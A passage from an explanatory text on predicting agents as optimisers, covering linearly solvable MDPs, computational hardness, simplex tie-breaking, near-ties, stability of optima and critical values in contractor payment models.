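*Linear-Quadratic Problems*, a textbook section on motion planning, says the solution doesn't extend to nonlinear systems or to linear systems among obstacles. Suppose the agent at 10 isn't allowed to stop between 3 and 5. The rule would send it to 3.82, which is forbidden, so the predictor has to compare the two edges. The total cost of the move and the rest of the journey is $49 + 14.6 = 63.6$ through 3 and $25 + 40.5 = 65.5$ through 5, so the agent will go to 3. One obstacle adds one comparison, but with many obstacles in several dimensions the agent may have to choose a side of each, and those choices affect each other.

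### Making the equation linear

The minimum over actions is what makes the Bellman equation awkward to solve. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced a class of MDPs in which a formula replaces it. The system has a default behaviour $p(x' \mid x)$, the probability of moving from $x$ to each next state if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose any other probabilities $u(x' \mid x)$, as long as it gives no chance to a move that is impossible by default. In each state it pays

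$$q(x) + \sum_{x'} u(x' \mid x) \log \frac{u(x' \mid x)}{p(x' \mid x)}$$

The first term is the cost of being in the state. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent follows the default and grows as the agent departs from it. For example, if a move has a 1 per cent chance by default, making it certain adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

Todorov then replaced each value $v(x)$ with $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$, which he calls desirability, since it is high where the remaining cost is low. The best probabilities are proportional to $p(x' \mid x)\,z(x')$, and the Bellman equation becomes

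$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')$$

This is a set of linear equations with no minimum in it.

Suppose a corridor has a left exit, two rooms and a right exit. By default, someone in either room moves left or right with equal probability. Being in the rooms is free, leaving by the left exit is free, and leaving by the right exit costs 1. The desirabilities of the exits are 1 and $e^{-1} = 0.368$, so

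$$z_1 = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12 z_2, \qquad z_2 = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12(0.368)$$

The solution is $z_1 = 0.789$ and $z_2 = 0.579$. In the second room the agent goes left with probability 0.68. From that room it eventually leaves by the left exit 58 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for an agent moving at random.

Because the equations are linear, solutions for different goals can be combined. If the left exit has a desirability of 1 and the right exit 0, the rooms have desirabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Swapping the exits' values gives 1/3 and 2/3. Adding 0.368 times the second solution to the first gives 0.789 and 0.579 again. If the right exit had a final cost of 2 instead, the weight would be 0.135, with no new equations to solve. Todorov shows in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* that this works whenever the goals differ only in their final costs and share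 the same default behaviour, running costs and end states.

The values of an ordinary MDP don't add up like this. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that having learned to reach each of two points usually doesn't help a robot arm act optimally when reaching either point will do. For instance, if there is £10 at each end of a corridor and the agent can collect only one prize, its position is worth £10, the same as if there were only one prize. In Todorov's class the desirabilities add, so a sum of goals means "either of these", with weights, and the agent doesn't collect both rewards.

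Few real problems have exactly this form, but some are close to it. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov approximated shortest paths by making the penalty for each step so large that the penalty for departing from the default hardly mattered. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, the method was about five times faster than ordinary dynamic programming (working backwards through states), and rounding its results down gave the exact length of every path. He also converted a machine-repair problem with 100 possible machine conditions and 50 time steps. The resulting policy cost 0.9 per cent more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64 per cent more. He had no theoretical bound on the error of such conversions, so a predictor who uses one should test it on a version of the problem small enough for dynamic programming to solve exactly.

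### Why extra helpers may not speed it up

In the driver's problem, ten helpers can each calculate the value of one town in a stage, but only once the values for the next stage are known. If the outcome of every move is certain, they can avoid working stage by stage. They first find the cheapest route between every pair of towns two stages apart, then join these into the cheapest routes across four stages, then eight, and so on. A journey of 1,024 stages takes ten rounds of joining.

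Doubling fails if chance affects the moves. There is no longer one best way to get from one town to another, because the agent may not arrive, and its best moves in the first half of the trip depend on the value of every place it might have reached by the halfway point.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy is P-complete for MDPs in general, but can be done very fast in parallel for deterministic ones, where each action has only one possible result. Littman and colleagues note that a fast parallel method for MDPs would also give one for linear programs, and vice versa.

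Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, turn a logical circuit, such as "(a or b) and (c or d)", into an MDP. Each gate becomes a state, and the agent moves from the output towards the inputs. It chooses which way to go at an "or" gate, and a coin toss decides at an "and" gate. It wins a prize if it reaches a true input. If only a and d are true, the agent can always win. If only a is true, it can win half of the time. The agent can therefore be sure of the prize exactly when the circuit's output is true. This is why MDPs are difficult to solve quickly in parallel: a method that did so would also evaluate every circuit quickly, however long its chain of gates, and most researchers think that is impossible.

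One pass through a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, is a parallel computation with a fixed number of layers. Researchers have proved that if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, one pass can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit with gates that count their inputs can compute. The problems these circuits can solve are among the easiest to solve in parallel. So unless every polynomial-time problem has a fast parallel solution, no such transformer can find the optimum of every written-out MDP in one pass, however much it is trained. Long deterministic journeys are probably out of reach too, because the number of doubling rounds grows with the length of the journey but the number of layers is fixed.

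These limits apply as problems grow. A large enough network can handle all problems up to a given size, if only by storing the answers. A single pass may also be enough if the horizon is short or the problem resembles those in the training data. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass for every word. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time calculation, including value iteration over a moderate horizon. We should therefore expect a model that reasons at length to do better than one that must answer immediately at predicting agents in uncertain situations with many stages.

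### When there are too many states

Polynomial time in these results means polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no variables make 1,073,741,824 states. A table with one eight-byte value per state takes up 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. With 60 variables, the table would take up 9.2 million terabytes.

The number of states also grows quickly when continuous quantities are divided into levels. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov described an arm moving in a plane by its two joint angles, two joint speeds and a timer. Dividing each angle and speed into 51 levels, and the timer into three, gave about 20 million states, and a computer solved the problem in under two minutes. A model with two such arms would need about $4.6 \times 10^{13}$ states even without timers.

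A problem with many states may have a short description and still be hard to solve. If each of 30 variables depends on only three others, 240 probabilities describe what an action does. But Lusena and colleagues prove that, for MDPs described this way, even finding a policy within a fixed amount of the best is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time method, so no general method can run in time polynomial in the length of the short description. NP-hardness would show this only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved. Their proof uses rewards too large to write out in full, so it doesn't settle how hard it is to get close when rewards are modest.

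Such problems also come up in practice. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) showed in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that deciding how best to route and order jobs in a network of queues is EXP-complete. The state includes the length of every queue, so a network of 20 queues with up to nine jobs each has $10^{20}$ states.

### When the agent can't see the state

A doctor may have to choose treatments without knowing which disease a patient has. The best treatment then depends on the whole history of symptoms and test results. If there are three possible observations at each step, a plan for 20 steps has to cover about 5.2 billion histories.

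*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning with partly hidden states is PSPACE-complete. It also shows that, even after unlimited advance computation, an agent most likely can't carry out the best policy using polynomial time and memory as it goes along. So we shouldn't assume that an agent facing partly hidden states acts optimally, and its goal alone may be a poor guide to what it does.

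Finding a merely good policy, rather than the best one, is still hard. Lusena and colleagues show that if any polynomial-time method could guarantee a fixed share of the optimal value, however small, then every PSPACE problem could be solved in polynomial time. They stress that this result is about guarantees, and that fast methods often do well on particular cases. The problem is easier when only a few states look alike to the agent, or when a small memory is enough, as in a well-known test maze that needs only one bit.

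A predictor also has to know what the agent knows. If we know a bridge is closed and the driver doesn't, a value function computed from what we know predicts a detour, but she will probably drive up to the bridge and turn round.

### When the end is far away

Value iteration takes one sweep per step, so a horizon of a million steps takes a million sweeps, although that number has only 20 binary digits. A horizon with 100 binary digits would take about $10^{30}$ sweeps. Balaji and colleagues proved that finding the best first action for a horizon written in binary is EXPTIME-complete, which settled a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987. If the horizon is no longer than some polynomial in the size of the MDP, the problem is only P-complete.

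In the hard cases, the best action may keep changing with the exact number of steps left. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for being in a particular room after exactly a given number of steps. Being there one step early earns no reward, so the agent can't just head for the room and wait.

Most practical goals aren't so sensitive. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H*, showed that a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in time that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, and an exactly optimal one if the problem is stable in a certain sense. Discounting helps explain this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its original size, so ignoring it changes the agent's choice only if two actions are almost tied.

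### Counting the states that matter

Before building a table, a predictor needs a description of the state that includes everything relevant to the agent's future options and costs. A description leaves something out if two histories lead to it but the agent could do better by continuing differently after each. A driver in town C with a full tank faces different costs from one with an empty tank, so fuel belongs in the state. Tracking five fuel levels multiplies the number of states by five. Todorov added the timer to the arm model for a similar reason. Without it, the model would have counted a movement as finished whenever the hand's speed passed through zero, including at the start.

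The opposite error is to include variables that don't matter. To avoid this, we can start with the variables that appear in the costs, then keep adding any that affect those already on the list under at least one action, until there are no more to add. The 100 indicator lights on the thermostat don't affect the temperature or the cost of heating, so this procedure never adds them. If the remaining variables fall into groups that don't affect each other, with separate actions and costs, each group can have its own table. Thirty yes-or-no variables in three groups of ten need 3,072 entries instead of about a billion.

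Many of the remaining states may be out of reach. Littman and colleagues give the example of an investor who knows today's price, which limits the prices that are likely in the near future. Suppose a share either rises or falls each day by a fixed ratio, so that a rise followed by a fall brings it back to where it was. Over 250 days it can follow about $1.8 \times 10^{75}$ paths, but many of them meet at the same price, so there are only 31,626 combinations of day and price. But if the investor's payment depends on the average price over the year, paths that meet at the same price may have different averages. The state must then include the running total, which creates far more combinations. A program can check whether paths merge by listing the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on. If the number doubles at every step, the paths aren't merging, and a table will only work for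 a short horizon.

Sometimes merging states is useful even though the table stays large. A courier with 20 parcels to deliver in any order can choose among about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. What she should do next depends on where she is and which parcels she has delivered, but not on the order of delivery. In a town with 400 street corners, that makes about 419 million states. Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020), in *Jump Operator Planning*, shrink such problems by first working out how to reach each sub-goal from anywhere, and then planning only over the places where sub-goals are achieved. For the courier, this leaves about 21 million states. Each further parcel more than doubles the number, so the method would be infeasible with 60 parcels.

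If the table omits a relevant variable, the agent will act differently on two visits to what the predictor thinks is the same state. A difference in what the agent knew, or a tie between two actions, can have the same effect. If the agent's choice changes after a particular event, such as running low on fuel, that event is a good candidate for the missing variable. If nothing in the agent's past seems to explain the difference, a tie is more likely, and comparing the two actions in the table will show whether there is one.

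## Whether the goal has one optimum, and how firmly it fixes it

The greedy algorithm, the methods for convex goals and working backwards through states all find the best score and at least one option that achieves it. If several options tie, the agent may stop at any of them. When links BC and AC both cost 2, we can predict how much the cable company will spend but not which link it will build. To predict that, we would need to know how the company searches, and sometimes even a complete description of the search doesn't help much.

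### When the search breaks the tie

A computer can find an optimum of any linear program in polynomial time, but an agent that uses the simplex method stops at one particular optimum. George Dantzig, who invented the method, proposed that the agent move from corner to corner of the feasible set, always taking the move that improves the score at the fastest rate. *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Fearnley and Savani, 2014) proves that when several optima tie, working out which one an agent following this rule will reach is PSPACE-complete.

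Their proof builds a linear program whose simplex walk carries out a long computation. The computation starts with a list of $n$ bits and applies a logical circuit to it $2^n$ times, each time replacing the list with the circuit's output. Deciding whether a particular bit ends up as 0 is PSPACE-complete, because one pass through the circuit can represent one step of a computer with limited memory.

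The linear program describes a Markov decision process, so each simplex step changes the policy's action in one state, and Dantzig's rule picks the change with the largest immediate gain. Some states represent bits, with the value set by which of two actions the policy takes there, and others act as gates. Fearnley and Savani control the order of the changes with actions that succeed only with some small probability and otherwise leave the agent where it is. Lowering that probability reduces the immediate gain from switching to an action, even if its eventual value is the same.

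They set these probabilities so that every change that computes the circuit's output gains at least 3.5, while a change that advances a clock gains at most 0.5. The rule therefore finishes each round of the circuit before the clock ticks. The clock, adapted from Melekopoglou and Condon's example of a very slow policy iteration, runs through $2^n$ phases. One copy of the circuit computes while a second copy loads the result into its own inputs, and the two swap roles at each tick.

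When the clock stops, the choice between two actions in one state records the answer. A last change, which gains only 0.2, then makes a large reward available through both actions. The two actions are now tied, so the method never changes that choice again, and the optimum where the method stops still contains the answer. With 100 bits, the choice records the result of about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rounds of the circuit.

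If a linear program has only one optimum, a predictor can find the final state by any fast method. The walk to that state is still hard to predict. Fearnley and Savani also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether Dantzig's rule will ever bring a particular variable into its solution, and this result doesn't depend on ties between optima. A predictor could make the optimum unique by changing the program's numbers slightly at random, but an agent working on the original program might stop somewhere else.

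Some rules are much easier to predict. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2014) discusses the shadow vertex rule, which starts with an artificial problem for which the starting corner is optimal. The rule gradually turns this into the real problem and moves to a new corner whenever the current one stops being optimal. The path can be exponentially long, but if there are no ties, a predictor can tell whether a corner is on it by checking whether any blend of the two problems makes that corner optimal. This only requires solving inequalities in one unknown.

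These are worst cases, and the simplex method is usually quick in practice, so a predictor with a copy of the agent's program can often just run it. But Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports that some feasible sets have corners so far apart that the number of steps between them grows faster than any polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. If an agent starts at the wrong corner of such a set and moves only between neighbouring corners, it needs that many steps even with the best possible rule for choosing them. Meanwhile, the outcome has become easier to compute. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that OpenAI also found a strongly polynomial method for linear programs, which means the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the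 data have.

### How common ties are

Ties for the best outcome are rare if the numbers in a goal are drawn at random from a large enough range. Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved this in 1987 with the isolation lemma. Suppose each of $n$ items has a value drawn at random from the whole numbers 1 to $N$, and an agent wants the set with the highest total value from any fixed collection of allowed sets. The probability that only one set is best is at least $1 - n/N$. With 50 items and values from 1 to 5,000, it is at least 0.99.

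Ties for the best total are rare, even though 50 items form about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ sets and no set can be worth more than 250,000. If every set is allowed, an average of 4.5 billion sets share each possible total. To see why ties at the top are still rare, pick one item, say a lamp, and fix the values of all the others. Let $a$ be the best total among the allowed sets without the lamp, and let $b$ be the best total among the allowed sets with it, not counting the lamp's own value. If the lamp is worth more than $a - b$, every best set includes it, and if it is worth less, none does. Best sets can therefore differ on the lamp only if it is worth exactly $a - b$. Neither $a$ nor $b$ depends on the lamp's value, so the probability of this is at most 1 in 5,000. Two different best sets must differ on at least one of the 50 items, so the probability that there are two is at most 50 in 5,000.

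The values in real goals often follow a pattern instead of being random, so the predictor should expect ties. Shops charge round prices, factories make identical parts, and the courier's 184,756 shortest routes tie because every block is the same length. When a contractor's options tie, nothing in his goal requires him to choose the one his employer would prefer, though writers on contracts often assume he will.

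### A unique optimum can still be hard to find

Knowing that the optimum is unique makes the final state easy to predict for linear programs, but it doesn't help much for NP-hard problems. The isolation lemma shows why. Suppose a fast method worked only when the optimum was unique. Take a problem of choosing a set from 50 items, each worth a whole number of pounds, and give each item a random bonus of between 1 and 5,000 tiny units, where 250,001 units make a pound. The bonuses total less than a pound, so they can break ties but can't make a worse set worth more than a better one. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the new problem has a unique optimum, which is also an optimum of the original problem, so the method would solve the original too.

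Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had proved a similar result in 1986 for problems like 3-SAT, where any solution that meets a list of conditions will do. They added random conditions, each requiring that the number of true variables in a random selection be odd, or that it be even. Each condition removes about half the remaining solutions. If there are 1,000 solutions, eleven conditions leave exactly one at least 24 per cent of the time. Someone who doesn't know how many solutions there are can try one condition, then two, and so on, and repeat the process a few times.

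A fast method for problems with exactly one solution would give a fast randomised method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. That would mean NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an OpenAI model, includes a more extreme result, that no program can always decide whether an equation in whole numbers has a solution, even if we know it has at most one.

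### Near-ties

Now suppose the courier's blocks differ slightly in length. Each of the 220 blocks in her part of the city is 100 metres long plus a random whole number of thousandths of a millimetre, from 1 to 22,000. By the isolation lemma, she has a unique shortest route with a probability of at least 99 per cent. But the routes differ by less than half a metre over two kilometres, so she won't notice which is shortest, and we still can't predict which she'll take.

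Real agents usually stop near the optimum rather than exactly at it, so we need to know how far an agent can be from the best option while its score is still close to the best. Suppose the agent minimises a function $f$ whose curvature is at least $m$ in every direction, and that $x^*$ is its lowest point. Then

$$f(x) \ge f(x^*) + \frac{m}{2}\,\|x - x^*\|^2$$

An agent whose score is within $e$ of the best is therefore at most $\sqrt{2e/m}$ from the optimum. If $e = 0.01$, this bound is 0.1 when $m = 2$ and 10 when $m = 0.0002$. We can predict the score equally well in both cases, but the bound on the agent's choice is a hundred times wider in the flatter one.

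A goal may be steep in some directions and flat in others. For example, if an agent minimises $x^2 + 0.0001y^2$ and stops within 0.01 of the best score, its $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, but its $y$ may be anywhere from −10 to 10. We can predict $x$ fairly precisely but say little about $y$.

The shopper with £100 and three goods has a goal that is fairly flat around her best plan, which is to spend £50, £30 and £20. If she spends £55, £25 and £20 instead, her score falls by 0.007, which is as bad as losing 70p of her budget. Many people wouldn't spend time avoiding a loss that small.

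A predictor can find out how loosely such a goal fixes a choice by solving two more problems. It decides how far short of the best score the agent might stop, then finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity it wants to predict among all the options that score at least that well. If the original problem is convex and the quantity is a linear function of the options, both new problems are convex too. For the shopper, suppose the shortfall is at most 0.01, about the value of a pound. Her spending on the first good can then be anywhere from £43 to £57, which is precise enough for a shopkeeper ordering stock but not for someone predicting exactly what she will spend.

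When choices are all or nothing, options with nearly the same score may have little in common. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) describes the overlap gap, a property researchers use to explain why some large random problems are hard. In a problem with this property, two near-best solutions share either almost everything or much less, with nothing in between. For example, suppose an agent has to find a large group of people who are all strangers to each other. A group close to the largest possible size may have few members in common with another group just as large, and a predictor can't get from one to the other by small swaps without passing through worse groups.

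### How much error an optimum survives

A predictor also rarely knows the exact numbers in the agent's goal. Bilu and Linial (2009), in *Are stable instances easy?*, introduced a way to measure how much this matters. An instance is $\gamma$-stable if its optimum remains the only optimum when its numbers are multiplied by any factors between 1 and $\gamma$, which can differ from number to number.

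Once we know the optimum, we can test its stability by solving one more problem. If the goal is to minimise cost, we multiply the cost of everything the agent chose by $\gamma$, leave the other costs unchanged, and solve again. No other change within the allowed range is worse for the agent's choice, so if that choice is still the only optimum, the instance is $\gamma$-stable.

In the cable example, the company builds AB, BC and CD, which cost 1, 2 and 4, and leaves out AC and BD, which cost 3 and 5. If we multiply the costs of the three built links by 1.2, the greedy algorithm still chooses the same links. At 1.25, CD costs 5 and ties with BD, so the tree is stable up to a factor of 1.25. In the more expensive country, the company builds the same tree, but BC costs 10 and AC costs 11, so the tree is stable only up to a factor of 1.1, where those two links tie.

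Bilu and Linial show that an optimum stays the same under errors in our estimates of up to a factor $r$ in either direction exactly when the instance is $r^2$-stable. We can therefore be wrong by up to 11 per cent on every cost in the first country and still predict the right links, but in the second the limit is just under 5 per cent.

This kind of stability covers errors in the numbers the predictor has, but not numbers it has left out. Bilu and Linial give an example that we can restate with two offices. Each office splits into two hostile camps, everyone gets on with their own camp, and the only hostility between the offices is one mild dislike between two people. The goal is to divide everyone into two teams so that as much hostility as possible is between the teams. The best division puts every pair of enemies on opposite teams, and multiplying the dislikes by any positive numbers can't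 change that. But if the predictor doesn't know about the dislike between the offices, it has only an even chance of guessing which camp from the first office goes with which camp from the second.

### A hard problem that stability makes easy

Dividing people in this way is called Max-Cut. It is the same NP-hard problem as the two camps of enemies from earlier, except that some pairs may now dislike each other more than others. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that even guaranteeing more than about 88 per cent of the best total is NP-hard in the worst case. Bilu and Linial showed that a simple algorithm finds the best division exactly if the instance is stable enough.

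Suppose four people dislike each other to these degrees:

| AB | CD | AC | BD | AD | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The best division is A and B against C and D, which separates 18 of the 20 points of dislike. It remains the only best division as long as no dislike grows by a factor of 4 or more. If the dislike between A and B and the dislike between C and D both rose from 1 to 4, A and D against B and C would tie with it at 18.

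The algorithm builds up groups of people, each divided into two sides. Everyone starts in a group of their own. The algorithm repeatedly takes a group with the fewest members and joins it to another group. Any two groups can be joined in two ways, depending on which sides are combined. The algorithm picks the group and the way of joining that give the most dislike between members of the two groups who end up on opposite sides.

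It starts with A and puts C on the opposite side, because A's strongest dislike, at 5, is of C. It then puts D opposite B for the same reason. The two pairs can be combined in two ways. Putting A with B separates AD and BC, which are worth 8, and putting A with D separates AB and CD, which are worth 2. It therefore puts A with B, which gives the best division.

To see why the algorithm works, suppose it makes its first mistake when it joins a group with $k$ members to another group. Until then, it has divided every group as the best division does. Now swap the two sides of the group with $k$ members in the best division. The swap separates the dislike that the algorithm chose, which the best division does not. It may lose the dislike that the best division separates between this group and each of the others. None of these losses is larger than the gain, because the algorithm picked the largest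 amount available. If the group has links to $J$ others, the total loss is therefore at most $J$ times the gain. Multiplying the dislike that the swap gains by $J$ would make the swapped division at least as good as the best one, which is impossible if the instance is $\gamma$-stable and $\gamma$ is at least $J$.

We still need to work out how large $J$ can be. Suppose there are $n$ people, and each has dislikes involving at most $d$ others. Every group has at least $k$ members, so there are at most $n/k$ groups. A group of $k$ members has at most $kd$ links in total, so it has links to at most $kd$ groups. The product of these two limits is $dn$, so the smaller one, and hence $J$, is at most $\sqrt{dn}$, whatever $k$ is. The algorithm is therefore always right if the instance is $\gamma$-stable for some $\gamma$ greater than $\sqrt{dn}$. In the example, $\sqrt{3 \times 4}$ is about 3.5 and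 the instance is stable up to a factor of 4, so the condition holds.

This threshold quickly becomes demanding. With 100 people who all dislike each other to some degree, the best division must survive a hundredfold error in any of the numbers. If each person dislikes at most four others, it must still survive a twentyfold error. In *On the practically interesting instances of MAXCUT*, Bilu, Daniely and colleagues (2012) removed the dependence on how many others each person dislikes, so a factor of about 30 is enough for any 100 people, but they called the new threshold "still impractical".

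*Bilu–Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) then reduced the threshold much further, to a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, and later work brought it down to about $\sqrt{\log n}$. For a million points with ten links each, $\sqrt{dn}$ is about 3,162 and $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.7, although the constant would change the actual threshold.

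Their method gives each person an arrow of length one that can point in any direction in a space with many dimensions, instead of assigning them to one of two sides. The goal is to point the arrows of people who dislike each other in directions as different as possible. This is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it. If the best arrows all lie along a single line, they divide the people into two sides. This division must be the best one, because every division corresponds to some arrangement of the arrows. Makarychev and colleagues proved that the arrows always lie along a single line if the instance is stable enough.

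A predictor doesn't need to know in advance whether an instance is stable to use this method. If the arrows line up, the answer is right, and if they don't, that proves that the instance isn't stable enough. The earlier algorithms could give a wrong answer without any warning. A warning is valuable because Bilu and colleagues don't know how to test whether a given division is stable, and suspect that it is hard. (The test of solving the problem again is no help here, because the new problem is also a Max-Cut problem.)

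Bilu and Linial conjectured that some constant amount of stability is enough, however many people there are. Makarychev and colleagues showed that an algorithm that worked at constant stability and never gave a wrong answer would also give a way to approximate another problem, Sparsest Cut, to within a constant factor. Sparsest Cut asks for the division of a network that cuts the least capacity for the demand it separates. Such an approximation is impossible if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. Therefore, unless P = NP, only algorithms that sometimes give wrong answers on unstable instances could confirm Bilu and Linial's conjecture.

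### Problems that stay hard

A firm optimum isn't always easy to find. Makarychev and colleagues proved that if people must be divided into three or more camps instead of two, no amount of stability makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, unless NP = RP. An extreme case shows why. Suppose there is exactly one way to divide people into three camps so that nobody shares a camp with an enemy. That division is as stable as possible, because every other division puts some enemies together and so is worse, however strong or weak each dislike is. But finding it is hard, because it is a single-solution problem of the kind Valiant and Vazirani showed to be hard. With two camps the same case is easy, because we can start with anyone, put their enemies in the other camp, put the enemies' enemies back in the first, and so on.

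In clustering, or sorting points into groups of similar ones, the amount of stability required depends on the exact goal. *The Computational Complexity of Almost Stable Clustering with Penalties* (2025) describes polynomial-time methods for goals that measure the distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. The first method required 3-stable instances, and a later one required 2-stable instances. *Exact Sum-of-Radii Clustering under Any Constant Stability* (Ravichandran and Reyzin, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for minimising the total radius of the clusters on $\gamma$-stable instances, for every fixed $\gamma$ above 1. Minimising the total diameter is hard for every fixed $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, unless NP = RP.

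Even the sum-of-radii result is of limited practical use when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because the running time is $n$ raised to a power proportional to $(\gamma - 1)^{-5}$. That factor is 32 when $\gamma = 1.5$ and 100,000 when $\gamma = 1.1$.

### Whether only stable instances matter

Bilu and Linial argue that hard instances of these problems mostly don't matter. For example, people who sort proteins into families use measurements that contain errors. If small errors could change the best grouping, they learn little about the proteins from it, so they have little reason to want it. Bilu and colleagues quote the computer scientist Tali Tishby's remark that many practitioners think clustering is "either easy or pointless".

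Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012), in *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*, tried to make this precise. They call a clustering good if every point is, on average, at least $\gamma$ times closer to its own cluster than to any other, and every cluster contains at least a certain share of the points. If the share and $\gamma$ are fixed and $\gamma$ is greater than 1, an algorithm can find all the good clusterings in polynomial time. It takes a small random sample, tries every way of dividing it up, and puts each remaining point with the part of the sample it is closest to on average. This supports Tishby's remark, but only when there are few clusters. In a related version that allows many small clusters, the problem is easy when $\gamma$ is above 3 but NP-hard when it is 2.5, so a well-separated clustering may still be hard to find.

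Stable instances are also very rare among random ones. Bilu and Linial concede that, under reasonable models, the probability of stability is either zero or shrinks to zero as the problem grows, but they reply that the few stable instances include all the realistic clustering problems. This is plausible for data that really does fall into groups, but it's an empirical claim that a theorem can't establish. Data might also be stable enough to survive a 10 per cent error in every measurement but not stable enough to meet the theorems' requirements for any of the practical algorithms.

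The argument is also weaker for predicting agents than for finding patterns in data. A scientist who finds that two groupings are almost equally good can decline to choose, but a retailer has to open its shops somewhere. If two plans are almost equally profitable, the choice may not matter much to the retailer's owners, but it matters a great deal to people in a town that gets a shop under only one of them.

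People can't reliably predict the retailer's choice from its goal if the error in their profit estimates is larger than the difference in profit between the plans. Faster computers wouldn't help, because they lack either accurate enough profit figures or knowledge of how the retailer breaks near-ties. They could learn more by finding out which plan the retailer considered first, or which sites it has already surveyed.

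## Working out the optimum for every goal in advance

Stability measures how far the numbers in a goal can move before the best choice changes. If we keep moving them and record each new best choice, we get a table that covers a whole family of goals. For example, suppose a commuter can take a bus (£4, 70 minutes), drive (£7, 45 minutes) or take a train (£12, 30 minutes), and she minimises the fare or driving cost plus the value of her travel time. She takes the bus if she values an hour at less than £7.20, drives if she values it at between £7.20 and £20, and takes the train above that. £7.20 and £20 are critical values, the settings of the goal at which the best choice switches. A transport planner who has worked them out can predict the choice of any commuter with these three options from how much she values an hour, and a rough estimate of that is usually enough.

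The planner calculates the optimum for every goal once, then looks up the answer to each question. This is practical if the family of goals has only a modest number of different optima, or if the optima follow a pattern that a formula or a neural network can capture.

### Every share a contractor might be offered

The contract model that Feldman surveys is a good place to count optima. A client earns a reward if a project succeeds, but she can't see how hard her contractor works, so she pays him a share $\alpha$ of the reward if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. He chooses a set $S$ of actions to maximise

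$$\alpha f(S) - c(S)$$

where $f(S)$ is the probability of success, $c(S)$ is the total cost of the actions, and the reward counts as 1. Each share between 0 and 1 gives him a slightly different goal, so there are infinitely many goals.

In one example, three actions add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The contractor takes an action once his share times the added probability covers the cost. The shares at which this happens are $0.1/0.3 = 1/3$ for the first action, $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ for the second and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for the third.

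| Contractor's share | Actions he takes | Probability of success | Client's expected income at the lowest share in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 0.5 | first | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | first and second | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and above | all three | 1 | 0.20 |

A predictor who knows only that the share is between 0.55 and 0.75 can still say exactly what the contractor will do. The client can also use the table to choose what share to offer. Paying more within a row gets her nothing extra, so she only has to compare the lowest share in each row, and she does best by offering 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the contractor gains nothing from the second action, so a cautious client would offer slightly more.

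### Finding all the critical values

When actions affect each other, we can't treat them one at a time, but we can still find every critical value. Each set's score is a straight line in $\alpha$ that starts at $-c(S)$ and has slope $f(S)$, and the contractor always chooses the set whose line is highest. Two lines cross at most once, so as his share rises, he only moves to sets with a higher probability of success and never goes back to a set he has left.

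If we can work out his best set of actions at any single share, we can find all the critical values by starting from the two ends of the range. In the example, he does nothing at 0 and takes all three actions at 1. The lines for these two sets cross at 0.6, where both score 0. The first two actions together score 0.1 there, so at least one other set is best somewhere in between, and we repeat the procedure on each side of 0.6. Between 0 and 0.6, the lines for doing nothing and for the first two actions cross at 0.4, where the first action alone scores 0.02 and beats both. The next crossings are at 1/3, 0.5 and 0.8. At each of these, no set beats the two whose lines cross, so these are the critical values and we can stop.

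With $k$ critical values, this takes at most $2k + 1$ calculations of a best set, which is seven here. Feldman traces the method to a 1976 paper by Eisner and Severance. Once the list exists, even one with 1,000 critical values needs only about ten comparisons to find the right row.

### How long the table can get

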